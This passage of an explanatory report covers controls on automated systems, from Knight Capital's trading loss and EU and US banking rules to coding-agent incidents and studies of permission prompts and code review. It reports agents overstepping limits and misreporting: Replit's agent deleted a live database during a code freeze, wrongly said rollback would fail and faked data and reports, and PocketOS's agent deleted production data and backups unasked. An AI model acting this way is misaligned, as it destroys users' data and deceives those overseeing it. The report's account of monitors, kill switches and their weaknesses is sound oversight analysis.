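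### What the market access rule required

Almost two years earlier, the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) had described this kind of failure. In its example, a faulty program repeats an order 1,000 times a second, each for an average of 300 shares at $20 a share. If staff took two minutes to notice, the program would send 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

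To prevent this, the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, usually called the market access rule, for brokers that trade directly on exchanges or give their customers direct access. Brokers had to comply with part of the rule from July 2011 and all of it from November 2011, so it fully applied to Knight by August 2012. The table lists its main requirements.

| Requirement | Role | What the SEC found at Knight |
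| --- | --- | --- |
| Block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that look like errors, before they reach the market | Control | No company-wide limit could stop orders, and nothing compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it |
| Keep the limits under the broker's direct and exclusive control, with narrow exceptions | Protects the control | No violation found |
| Review the controls at least once a year and document the review | Assurance, as far as the reviewer is independent | The reviews did not consider whether SMARS might malfunction |
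| Have the chief executive certify each year that the controls comply and the review took place | Accountability for the assurance | The certificate did not state that the controls complied |

A broker must apply the limits before it sends an order, because a later check can only show what it has already bought. The limits must also catch mistakes that build up over many orders, since an order for 100 shares can be reasonable the first time but a serious mistake by the thousandth. A broker needs a total limit for each customer and for itself, and its error checks must look for duplicate orders and for unusual prices or sizes over a short period.

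The requirement of exclusive control ended a practice called naked access, in which customers' orders went out under a broker's identity without passing through any of the broker's checks. Some brokers had relied on their customers' assurances that suitable checks existed. The rule still lets a broker leave some checks to a customer that is also a registered broker and is better placed to do them.

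The rule's assurance requirements are weaker than its controls. The rule lets a broker review itself, and the chief executive who certifies the result has an interest in it. Signing can make an executive take the review more seriously, but it adds no evidence. The certificate is based on periodic tests of the controls, according to *Market Access Rule* by FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. Regulators can also examine a broker, aided by the written description of its controls that the rule requires. Knight's description was incomplete and partly inaccurate for about a year after the rule first applied.

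### Why Knight's reviews missed the danger

Staff from Knight's compliance, technology and business teams reviewed its controls. They listed the controls that existed, confirmed that they worked as intended, and concluded that Knight complied with the rule. A review of existing controls can't reveal a missing one. For instance, Knight could have confirmed that its price limit blocked orders priced more than 9.5% away from the market, but that test wouldn't have checked the number of orders. The limit also didn't apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, including the 212 that caused the loss.

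Later reviews had the same weakness. Knight's staff disagreed about whether some written procedures required them to evaluate the controls or only identify them. In October 2011, a trading desk kept using test data after a disaster drill and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed the problem at that desk but didn't consider whether its other systems could also send wrong orders.

In March 2012 Knight's chief executive certified that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error and that he believed he was certifying the controls themselves. Eight senior employees had signed supporting statements with a similar error, and none of the nine signatories had corrected the wording.

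The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the losses. That is probably right, but it is easier to see afterwards which of a company's many installations needed a second look. The capital limit would have stopped the orders whatever their cause, without anyone having to predict that an old feature would start running again. A reviewer only had to ask what would happen if SMARS sent far too many orders.

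Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. It also had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls and software development and to report to Knight and the SEC at the same time. This was closer to assurance than anything the rule had required before. The penalty was less than 3% of what Knight lost on the trades. The risk of such losses had given Knight a far stronger reason than any likely fine to check its controls properly, but it was not enough.

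### Limits, throttles and kill switches in Europe

The EU's rules for trading software are more detailed. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires several controls that work at different moments:

- Order limits block an order if its price, value or size is outside a set range. Another limit caps the number of messages a firm can send to an exchange.
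- A throttle counts how many times a trading strategy has run. After a set number, it disables the system until a designated employee turns it back on.
- Real-time alerts must appear within five seconds of a problem. The trader in charge has to monitor the program, and so does someone independent of the trader.
- A kill function lets the firm immediately cancel any or all orders that have not yet traded.

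The throttle best fits Knight's fault. Knight's trades averaged about 100 shares, so limits on individual orders might have let most of them through. At Knight's pace, a five-second alert would have come after about 7,400 trades, and staff would still have had to work out what was wrong. The kill function alone would not have been enough, because SMARS would have kept sending new orders after the firm cancelled the old ones. The EU therefore also requires arrangements to shut down the program.

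Firms must test a trading program away from the live market before they use it, and a designated person must review any material change to the live system. Every year, firms must also test whether their systems can handle twice the highest volume of the previous six months. Risk management staff write an annual validation report, internal auditors, if the firm has any, check it, and senior managers approve it. This makes the reviewers more independent of the traders than the US rule requires, but the firm still assesses itself.

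Britain kept these rules after leaving the EU, and the *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) by the FCA, its financial conduct regulator, gives some idea of how well they work. The review covered ten firms that trade algorithmically. All ten had adequate controls on orders before they left the firm. Their assurance was less consistent. Some self-assessments skipped parts of the rules, some firms tested their programs against too few market conditions, and some compliance staff knew too little about the programs to challenge the traders. A few firms had brought in external auditors, who often found things to improve. Ten firms is a small sample, and the FCA relied on documents, data and meetings without reporting any tests of its own. Still, the review suggests, as Knight's case does, that installing a limit is easier than showing that the limits are complete.

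ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's markets regulator, deals with a fault very like Knight's. It asks firms to add up the small orders a program sends and check that the total doesn't exceed the original order, so that the program can't get stuck in a loop. It also tells firms to set "hard blocks" that traders can't override or get round by splitting an order, the way the supplier in the first section split an £8,000 bill.

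ESMA treats a program that only tells a trader about an opportunity as outside the algorithmic trading rules, provided that the trade itself isn't algorithmic. Bad advice from such a program is left to the firm's general controls. If a program sets an order's price, timing or quantity, the rules apply even if a trader must approve the order.

Some firms now use neural networks or generative AI to produce trading signals, which conventional programs turn into orders, often with no human involved. ESMA tells firms to take this into account when they set limits, and to watch for small adjustments to a model that add up to a large, untested change. The limits themselves can stay the same, because a $10 million order is the same size whether or not a neural network suggested it.

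### What carries over to AI agents

That last point is encouraging for agents that handle money. A company could cap the value of an agent's payments, disable the agent after a set number of repeats, and check outgoing payments against incoming invoices. The agent shouldn't be able to change these limits, just as a broker's customers can't change the broker's limits. The company would also have to retest the agent whenever the supplier changed the underlying model. ESMA lists retraining among the changes that call for new tests, and holds trading firms responsible for software they buy.

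Other agents are harder to limit because their actions have no common unit. Every share order has a price and a size, so a broker can add up thousands of orders and compare the total with its capital. There is no such way to add up a deleted file, a changed password and an email to a customer. Limiting the number of actions doesn't solve this. With a limit of 100 an hour, an agent could delete 100 temporary files or 100 customers' records, and a single command that deleted a million records would count as one action.

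A company can prevent some of the harm by limiting an agent's effects instead of its commands. Its database could require approval for deleting more than 1,000 records an hour, however many commands the agent used. For actions that a numerical limit doesn't suit, such as sending a confidential document to an outsider, the company could withhold access or require approval each time. Someone has to decide in advance which actions need which control, and a wrong decision would leave a gap that testing the existing limits wouldn't find. Knight's reviewers had a similar problem, even though they dealt only with share orders.

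Agents' mistakes can also be harder to undo. Knight could unwind its unwanted positions in the market, at a cost of about 7% of their value, but a company can't undo the leak of a confidential document. Limits that let a few mistakes through before stopping the program are reasonable for small trades, but not for actions where even one mistake is unacceptable.

Even stopping an agent takes preparation. A trading firm can usually cancel an unfilled share order cleanly, but an agent might be halfway through moving customer records between systems, with some deleted from the old system and not yet saved in the new one. The EU requires trading firms to be able to shut down a program without disrupting the market, and to test their arrangements every year. The equivalent test for an agent would be to stop it partway through a task on copies of the records and check whether any are lost.

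## How bank supervisors treat models that advise and agents that act

Unlike Knight's order router, most of the models that banks use can't trade or pay anyone. They estimate, for example, how many borrowers will default, and people decide what to do with the estimate. American supervisors have nevertheless had written guidance on testing these models since at least 2011. In April 2026 they revised it and left AI agents out. In November one of the supervisors issued a separate framework that covers agents.

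### What counts as a model

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7. The first section took its definitions of validation and effective challenge from SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve issued it on 17 April jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The agencies wrote it mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also be relevant to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models.

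The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. A credit score fits this definition. The agencies exclude simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet that adds up a customer's debts, and software that follows fixed rules with no such theory behind it. Cigna's code matching and Knight's order router would probably both have fallen outside the definition if a bank had run them.

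Model risk includes harm from decisions that people base on a model's output, so a model that cannot act can still be risky. An accurate model can also be risky if it is used for the wrong purpose. For example, a score that predicts credit card defaults well could do a lot of damage if a bank used it to price mortgages.

### Materiality

The agencies divide a model's risk into inherent risk and materiality. Inherent risk comes from the model's complexity, its assumptions, and the quality and limits of its data. Materiality depends on exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the output matters to the bank's business decisions, which the bank can often measure by the size of the portfolio. Purpose is what the bank uses the model for, and a model that helps manage financial risk or meet a regulatory requirement generally counts as riskier. The bank considers inherent risk in light of materiality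 to judge the overall risk.

Suppose a bank has two models, neither of which can take any action.

| | Call forecast | Mortgage default model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Method | Neural network with 300 inputs | Statistical formula with ten inputs |
| Who uses the output | A manager who plans next week's shifts on the phone line | A committee that sets aside money for bad loans |
| Inherent risk | Fairly high, because the method is complex | Lower, but it assumes that future borrowers will behave like past ones |
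| Exposure | About $15,000 of overtime in a bad week | 100,000 mortgages worth $40 billion |
| Purpose | Staffing | Managing financial risk and meeting regulatory requirements |
| Materiality | Low | High |

If the mortgage model predicts that 1% of borrowers will default next year, and the bank loses 40% of the value of each defaulted loan, the committee will set aside $160 million. If 1.5% default, the bank loses $240 million, which is $80 million more than it set aside. The model can contribute to this shortfall without moving any money itself, even if the committee read its report carefully.

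The call forecast is the more sophisticated of the two but needs much less attention. The bank can simply monitor its performance until its use changes, for instance if managers start using it to choose which branches to close.

### Validating the mortgage model

Reviewers of the mortgage model's design would check, among other things, whether its data include a fall in house prices. If the bank built the model on ten years of data without one, it may be accurate only until prices fall.

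The reviewers would also compare its predictions with what happened. The model predicts 1,000 defaults in a year, or about 250 in the first three months. If borrowers defaulted independently, chance would rarely move the three-month figure by more than about 30. A count of 375 would therefore be strong evidence against the model, and the bank would have it nine months before the year ended.

But borrowers don't default independently, because a recession hurts many of them at once. The 375 defaults could mean that the formula is wrong or that the economy has worsened. Reviewers can't tell which from the count alone, so they have to go back to the design and check its assumptions about unemployment. A bank needs both kinds of review, followed by continued monitoring, because its customers and products also change.

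Correcting the forecast would cost the bank $80 million in reserves, which gives managers a reason to resist. Effective challenge therefore requires influence as well as expertise. The agencies add that the quality of validation depends on its rigour rather than on how the bank organises its risk staff. That is reasonable, since a separate department can do poor work. But this standard also makes independence harder to verify, because an outsider can check an organisation chart more easily than a reviewer's objectivity.

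Banks should also validate models they buy, even if the vendor keeps the code secret. A bank that buys a credit score like SCHUFA's can still compare past scores with what borrowers repaid.

### The footnote that leaves agents out

Footnote 3 of the guidance excludes generative AI (which produces things like text and code) and agentic AI because the agencies consider both "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other AI, such as a neural network that estimates whether a card payment is fraudulent. The agencies expect banks to use their existing risk management to choose suitable controls for whatever the guidance excludes.

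This exclusion doesn't depend on whether a system advises or acts. Suppose loan officers at one bank get recommendations from a statistical score, and officers at another get them from a language model that has read the application. Both groups see "decline" and make the final decision themselves, but the guidance covers only the statistical score. The guidance also excludes a program that makes payments by fixed rules, because it is too simple.

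There is a good case for leaving agents out of the guidance. The 2011 guidance lasted fifteen years, but detailed advice on agents written in early 2026 might not have lasted one. The usual tests also fit agents badly. Roval AI's company blog post *SR 26-2 lands* points out that the guidance assumes a model produces an estimate, which a bank can check for accuracy. An agent produces actions, and the bank needs to know whether they are authorised, reversible and bounded. For example, an agent could pay the right supplier the right amount without authorisation.

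Putting unlike things in one category can itself be dangerous. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) gives the example of credit ratings in the early 2000s, when the market and regulators treated all AAA-rated debt as low risk, whether it was corporate bonds or complex bundles of mortgage securities. A bank that validated an agent as if it were a credit-scoring model and then called it safe could be making a similar mistake.

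Critics say the agencies left too much unsaid. An opinion piece in American Banker objects that the guidance doesn't settle who should govern agents, and questions whether a banker could name the one person accountable for each agent in a critical process without making a phone call. The agencies could have recommended assigning that person even without knowing how to validate an agent.

Novelty is also a weak reason to exclude a system altogether. The agencies' advice for models that a bank needs to use before validation is complete would suit an agent that nobody yet knows how to validate. Materiality and effective challenge would also apply to agents, since neither depends on the system producing a number. Even Roval AI, which thinks validation does not transfer, says that accountability, policies and independent audit do.

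The footnote is easier to defend as a postponement. Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks* reports that the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, called for an assessment of whether its AI guidance is "fit for the future". In June the OCC said that the three agencies planned to issue a request for information about model risk management and banks' use of AI "in the near future". *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that bank examiners had already begun asking about AI governance, vendors and kill switches in routine examinations.

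### The OCC's framework for generative AI and agents

On 4 November 2026, the OCC published a framework to help its examiners assess these systems, with Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence*. Following an executive order, the US government now uses "super intelligence" as its term for AI, including ordinary chatbots.

The OCC says a bank's controls could intensify as the potential consequences of an agent's failure or misuse grow. Risk ratings may depend on those consequences, on how much the bank has handed over to the system ("transfer of agency") and on human oversight, rather than on technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafting. The April guidance covers neither system if the drafting model is generative.

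The framework has sixteen components, which the OCC groups into six pillars. For an agent that pays a bank's suppliers, they would work roughly as follows:

- Purpose sets out what the agent may do, for example pay listed suppliers up to $10,000 each from one account.
- Risk is an assessment of what would happen if a payment were wrong.
- Control covers the measures that prevent wrong payments, including human review and cybersecurity.
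- Oversight settles who monitors the agent and who is accountable for it, which is the question in American Banker.
- Resilience is the bank's ability to detect a failure, contain it and recover while critical business continues.
- Assurance is evidence that the controls still work, from testing, documentation, checks on vendors, internal audit and independent challenge.

The OCC therefore keeps controls apart from the evidence about them, as NIST does.

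Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) explains that a bank may state an agent's purpose in testable terms, such as "pays listed suppliers up to $10,000" rather than "helps with accounts." If the agent acts outside its purpose, examiners may treat this as a control failure even when the result looks reasonable. For example, if the agent pays the bank's tax bill correctly and on time, the bank loses nothing but learns that the agent can pay someone who isn't on the list.

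### Three uses in four tiers

The framework also has four illustrative risk tiers. Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) lists them with the OCC's examples, some of which appear here.

| Tier | Typical system | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, critical | Acts directly with at least some autonomy; high impact; hard or impossible to reverse | Autonomous payment agent; real-time credit decisions |
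| 2, high | Acts directly while a person monitors it, or gives advice that carries great weight | AI-assisted underwriting; messages that an agent sends to customers |
| 3, moderate | Advises only; a person must approve; reversible; limited sensitive data | Summaries of internal documents for credit memos |
| 4, low | Takes no direct action, sees no customer or financial data, and stays fully under human control | Internal productivity tools; answering employees' general questions |

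In a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, Certavixx Technologies describes one AI model used for three tasks: drafting internal research summaries, recommending credit decisions to a human underwriter, and executing payments. The OCC's tiers separate these uses even though the model is the same.

The drafting assistant belongs in Tier 4 if it handles no customer or financial data. It moves to Tier 3 if it summarises documents for a credit memo, and to Tier 2 if it starts writing to customers on its own. A new login or a connection to the email system would be enough to change its tier, even if the model stayed the same.

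The credit recommender belongs in Tier 2, as AI-assisted underwriting. It would move to Tier 1 if the bank let it decide applications in real time. The payment agent is already in Tier 1.

So the recommender is only one tier below the payment agent, although a person makes every lending decision. The OCC evidently considers some advice risky, but not all of it, since the summaries are in Tier 3.

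Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists the seven factors behind the tiers: the consequences of the decision, reversibility, customer or financial impact, autonomy, data sensitivity, explainability, and provenance, which includes whether the model comes from an outside supplier. Like the military matrix, the list omits speed and volume. An examiner can consider them under financial impact, but only by thinking to add up the small payments. The framework also has no compulsory formula for combining the factors and no fixed set of controls for each tier, according to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026). Two careful examiners could therefore put the same agent in different tiers.

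### Reviewers who have time to object

Human review can lower a system's tier, so a bank has a reason to overstate that review. The OCC distinguishes a human in the loop, who approves an output or action before it takes effect, from a human on the loop, who watches the system as it acts and must have the authority and practical ability to step in.

Crowell & Moring reports that the OCC warns against reducing the human role to "a nominal click". A reviewer may need expertise, information, capacity and authority. Greenberg Traurig adds that high-volume approvals and monitoring that leaves too little time to intervene can both undermine oversight. This goes further than California's definition of human involvement, which requires knowledge and authority but does not require that the reviewer have enough time.

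Capacity is the easiest of these for an examiner to check. If four officers handle 600 of the credit recommender's files a day, they have just over three minutes for each. The examiner can work this out from a staff list and a day's count of applications, before opening any loan files. The same check works for monitoring. If an agent makes 40 payments a minute, the person watching has a second and a half for each one and could stop a bad payment only by chance.

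Giving officers enough time to review a system's output doesn't prove that they used it well. Crowell & Moring suggest that records of approvals and interventions can help show whether oversight was effective. These records are most useful when they show officers overruling the system for good reasons. A record with no interventions proves little unless the bank has also tested whether its officers catch known errors.

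### Testing a system that keeps changing

A bank can validate the mortgage model once and expect the same formula to give the same answer next month, but a language model may respond differently to the same instruction, and its supplier may replace it. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"* reports that the OCC thinks conventional validation may not be enough for such systems.

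Variable behaviour makes each test less informative. Suppose an agent mishandles a certain instruction one time in 50, at random. It would pass a single test 98% of the time, and the bank would have to give it the same instruction 149 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. If the supplier then updated the model, those results would be for a version the bank no longer had.

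Greenberg Traurig lists several kinds of testing in the framework, including red teams, who try to make the system misbehave, and language models that grade its output. A language model can grade every output for less money than any human team could. But a grader built on the same model as the agent may share its mistakes, so it isn't usefully independent until someone has compared its grades with those of human experts. According to Shaping Tomorrow's *After Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), IOSCO, the international association of securities regulators, noted in May that some members were already experimenting with AI that oversees other AI, and reported rising concern about control and accountability.

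Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) says that monitoring may cover rare events that could cause material harm as well as average performance. For example, 99.9% accuracy would be a poor result for a payment agent if the 0.1% of payments it got wrong were the largest ones.

The OCC also points out that an agent can keep running while doing the wrong thing, as Knight's program did. A monitor that only detects crashes would miss this. The controls the OCC suggests for agents include least privilege, rate limits, kill switches and tested fallback procedures.

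The OCC suggests more frequent or more substantial audit and independent challenge for some uses that are consequential, change quickly or have a lot of autonomy. This is sensible, because if a supplier updates an agent's model every month, an annual audit could be a dozen versions out of date by the time the next one begins. The bank also has to know when the model changes, and National Law Review reports that the OCC encourages banks to consider whether their vendors must give advance notice of material changes. The supplier may itself depend on another company's model, in which case the bank has no contract with the firm that makes the changes but is still accountable for the results.

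Independence also matters after a failure, because the team that ran the agent would have an interest in finding few victims. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) says banks may repair the harm by identifying everyone affected, assessing what each person lost, and having someone independently verify that the work is complete.

### What examiners can enforce

Neither document creates enforceable standards. The Federal Reserve and the other two agencies say they won't criticise a bank for failing to follow the April guidance, but they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The OCC says its framework sets no expectations for banks, and that it doesn't expect them to assess themselves against it.

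An examiner who wants a bank to fix a serious problem can issue a "matter requiring attention". According to Crowell & Moring, rules that took effect two days before the OCC published its framework allow this only for an actual violation of banking or related law, or for an imprudent practice that meets criteria for material financial risk. Departing from the framework is not enough on its own.

Suppose an examiner finds that nobody has tested a payment agent's kill switch. If the agent moves millions of dollars a day, the examiner may well be able to show a material financial risk before any money goes missing. The examiner would probably find it harder to make that case against a credit recommender that wrongly turns away a few hundred good borrowers a year, because most of the loss falls on the borrowers. The examiner might need to find a breach of another law, such as a ban on discriminatory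 lending.

The soft approach has some merit. Mayer Brown notes that the OCC mostly writes about what a bank "may" document or "could" consider, and that it expects to update the framework as the technology changes. A bank that finds a better control can adopt it without waiting for a new rule. A fixed checklist might also encourage banks to produce documents instead of evidence. But the approach leaves the amount of assurance to each bank's judgement and each examiner's persistence. Several law firms advise banks to compare their controls with the framework anyway. The firms have a commercial interest in giving that advice, but they are probably right that examiners will ask.

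### Britain

Britain's main rules on model risk, which the Bank of England published in 2023, have no exclusion like footnote 3. They apply to banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. The Bank of England's definition of a model includes qualitative as well as numerical outputs. It also asked banks to consider similar treatment for complex rule-based methods that materially affect decisions, which the American agencies exclude. The FCA said in 2025 that it would apply its existing rules to AI instead of writing new ones.

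A definition of "model" broad enough to cover agents doesn't make the existing tests suitable for them, though. In February 2026 the Bank of England held roundtables with firms on AI. Shaping Tomorrow reports the view that traditional validation "wouldn't be sustainable" as agents multiply, and that agents also challenge the idea of a human in the loop. The firms wanted to move towards testing, monitoring and guardrails around outcomes. This view seems to have come mainly from the firms, although Shaping Tomorrow presents it as a concession by regulators. The firms have a reason to exaggerate the problem because they would have to pay for the validation, but the time that reviews take supports their argument.

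Monitoring outcomes works well if the bank can see them. When an agent pays the wrong supplier, the right one will usually complain. But if a bank follows a model's recommendation to refuse a loan to someone who would have repaid it, the bank never learns of the mistake. Its records could show very few defaults and no errors. To find wrong refusals, the bank could lend small amounts to a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and see how many repay. Its losses on some of those loans would be part of the cost of testing the model.

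## Coding agents that change live company systems

Coding agents write software and run commands, and with a developer's login they can change systems that customers are using. They are also common. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that software engineering accounted for nearly half of agent actions through the company's public developer interface. Companies have already had outages and lost data after an agent ran the wrong command or, in at least one case, after a tool only gave advice.

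### A database deleted during a freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, spent 12 days testing Replit, a service whose agent builds and runs apps from instructions in ordinary English. After nine days of work on an app for a database of business contacts, he told the agent to freeze the code, according to an article republished in Universidad de Alicante's *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. When he came back, the agent had deleted the live database. He had also told it to "always show all proposed changes before implementing" (SFist, 2025).

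The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, would not work. He tried one anyway and got his data back, according to Fortune (2025). Replit had already explained in its documentation, quoted by The Stack, that a rollback covers database changes. Lemkin's lasting losses were mostly time and trust, but he could have lost the data permanently if he had believed the agent. He also complained that the agent had covered up bugs with fake data and fake reports, according to NDTV.

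The freeze was only an instruction, and nothing prevented the agent from acting against it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion "should never be possible", offered Lemkin a refund and promised an investigation. Replit began separating test databases from live ones automatically, improved its rollback system, and developed a planning-only mode in which users can work with the agent without risking live code. These fixes are sensible, but the announcement alone doesn't show that they work. An independent tester could check the separation by telling the agent to delete everything in a test app and seeing whether the live data survived.

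A tool that only suggested commands would almost certainly not have caused this loss. Lemkin would have had to run the deletion himself during a freeze he had ordered, and he wouldn't have needed to be a programmer to see that this was wrong.

### The Kiro outage at Amazon Web Services

In mid-December 2025, an interruption affected Cost Explorer, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. The Financial Times reported that it lasted 13 hours and began after engineers let AWS's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the newspaper's account, in which four people familiar with the matter said the agent had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". The agent had the same permissions as the engineer using it,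 and the engineer didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS normally requires.

Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. It called the event extremely limited, said no customers had contacted it about the interruption, and argued that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It also said Kiro asks for authorisation by default and the engineer had broader permissions than expected. The Financial Times reported a second outage involving another Amazon AI tool, but Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false".

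The two accounts of the December event are mostly compatible. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a reason to blame the settings, but it is right that a person with the same access could have deleted the environment. That is not very reassuring, because it means the access control was already faulty when the agent started work, and AWS apparently learned this from the outage. AWS then introduced staff training and mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

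If Kiro had only suggested the deletion, the engineer would have had to carry it out. Most engineers would probably hesitate before deleting a live environment, but one who was in a hurry and trusted the tool might not. A second reviewer could have caught the mistake either way.

### An outage caused by advice

In March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week. In one of them, shoppers couldn't check out or see prices for six hours. The Financial Times reported that an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that someone removed the reference before a meeting about the outages (cited in Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*).

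Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that one case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon doesn't say which incident this was, so the advice may not have caused the six-hour outage.

Amazon gave this account to defend its tools, but the account also shows that a tool can help cause an outage without running any commands. Amazon adds that its systems let the engineer's error have a broader impact than it should have. Limiting how far one change could spread would therefore have helped, whether a person or an agent made the change.

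Amazon's response is also in dispute. According to Fortune (2026), the Financial Times reported that senior engineers would have to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. If, as Amazon says, the incident involved no AI-written code, a rule that covered only such code would not have applied to it.

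### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026 its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and recent backups with one command to Railway, its cloud host. According to Jacobs in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, the agent came across a login problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume that it treated as part of the test system. The volume held both live data and the backups. The agent's access token, a kind of digital key, had broad permissions, and Railway's interface didn't require confirmation.

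The deletion took nine seconds. PocketOS still had a three-month-old backup, and its staff began rebuilding newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Some rental companies couldn't find records for customers who had arrived to collect a car, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Much of this account comes from the founder, Jer Crane. He blamed his suppliers' systems more than the agent's decision and had contacted lawyers.

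A tool that only made suggestions might have led to the same loss. A developer would have seen a proposal to delete a test volume, which can be a routine step, and the command might not have shown that the volume held live data. But the developer would have had time to check. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and it did so in nine seconds, too fast for anyone to notice and stop it.

### What people do with permission prompts

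Many coding agents can ask for permission before each command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of these prompts. This rate alone doesn't show that users are careless, because most of the commands are probably safe. Users also reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval.

Anthropic also commissioned a test that measured mistakes directly. A research company gave coding work to 1,053 paid testers and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic compared the testers' answers with those of auto mode, an automated check that reviews commands in place of the user. The table's figures are calculated from Anthropic's totals.

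| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the automated check caught 89%. Testers rejected about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is the clearest evidence in the coding cases that repeated approval makes people less careful.

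Human review also added little as a second layer. Of the 116 dangerous commands the automated check allowed, the testers caught six, or about 5%. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the automated check's. A company that added routine human approval after the automated check would therefore catch fewer additional dangerous commands than it would expect from the separate catch rates.

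The testers had none of their own code at risk, so they may have been less careful than a developer working on a live system. But they knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which could have made them more careful. Anthropic published the results to justify making auto mode the default for many customers. The 89% figure doesn't measure how often the check blocks safe commands. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

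### How much supervision agents get

Anthropic's February 2026 autonomy study examined nearly a million tool calls, the individual actions that agents take through software. It found that 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and that 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible.

These figures give a rough picture of how customers use agents, but they don't show whether the safeguards work. Anthropic had its own model, Claude, label the calls, and found that Claude sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when they had none. Anthropic therefore treats the figures for human involvement as upper bounds, although some customers may also review results later, where Anthropic can't see. It also couldn't reliably distinguish live actions from tests.

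The 0.8% figure amounts to about 8,000 actions in the sample. It gives every action the same weight, so an email to one customer counts as much as the deletion of a company's records. Whether an action is reversible can also depend on something outside the call. The PocketOS deletion would have been easy to undo if a recent backup had been stored elsewhere.

Anthropic also found that people supervise Claude Code differently as they gain experience. New users let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced do so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they are monitoring the agent, and argues against laws that would require a person to approve every action. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion, though its later experiment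 supports it. However, a person monitoring an agent can't interrupt an action that finishes too quickly, such as a nine-second deletion.

### More code than people can review

Developers usually submit code changes as pull requests, which a colleague can review before merging them into the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines 196,212 pull requests at a business software company whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling output with AI. The researchers were from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, except for one independent researcher, and the company's only role was to share its data.

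Between early 2025 and April 2026, the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The company had too few reviewers for the work, as Cigna had too few doctors, and it moved much of the review to software.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
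| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of changes without human review rose from 11% to 32% while the total tripled, so the number of unreviewed changes grew about ninefold. Human reviewers also commented on a smaller share of the pull requests they reviewed. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approvals without comment roughly doubled.

He and colleagues looked for a drop in quality and found no sudden one. The share of pull requests that developers merged was "essentially flat", although it fell from 91% to 85%. The share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly.

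Neither the merge rate nor the reversal rate can show that the code was as good as before. Developers can merge bad code if nobody reads it closely, so a steady merge rate is weak evidence of quality once review has become lighter. Reversals are better evidence because they happen after the code is in use, but they count only mistakes that someone noticed and chose to fix by reversing the change. He et al. warn that both measures miss defects, outages and code that will be hard to maintain. Reversals per developer also rose by about 40%. This was less than the rise in output, but customers are affected by the number of faults, not by the share of changes that are faulty.

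The results come from a single company that was unusually keen on AI. Still, they are better evidence than a vendor's figures would be that human review can decline without any change in the metrics managers usually watch.

### Controls for changes in bulk

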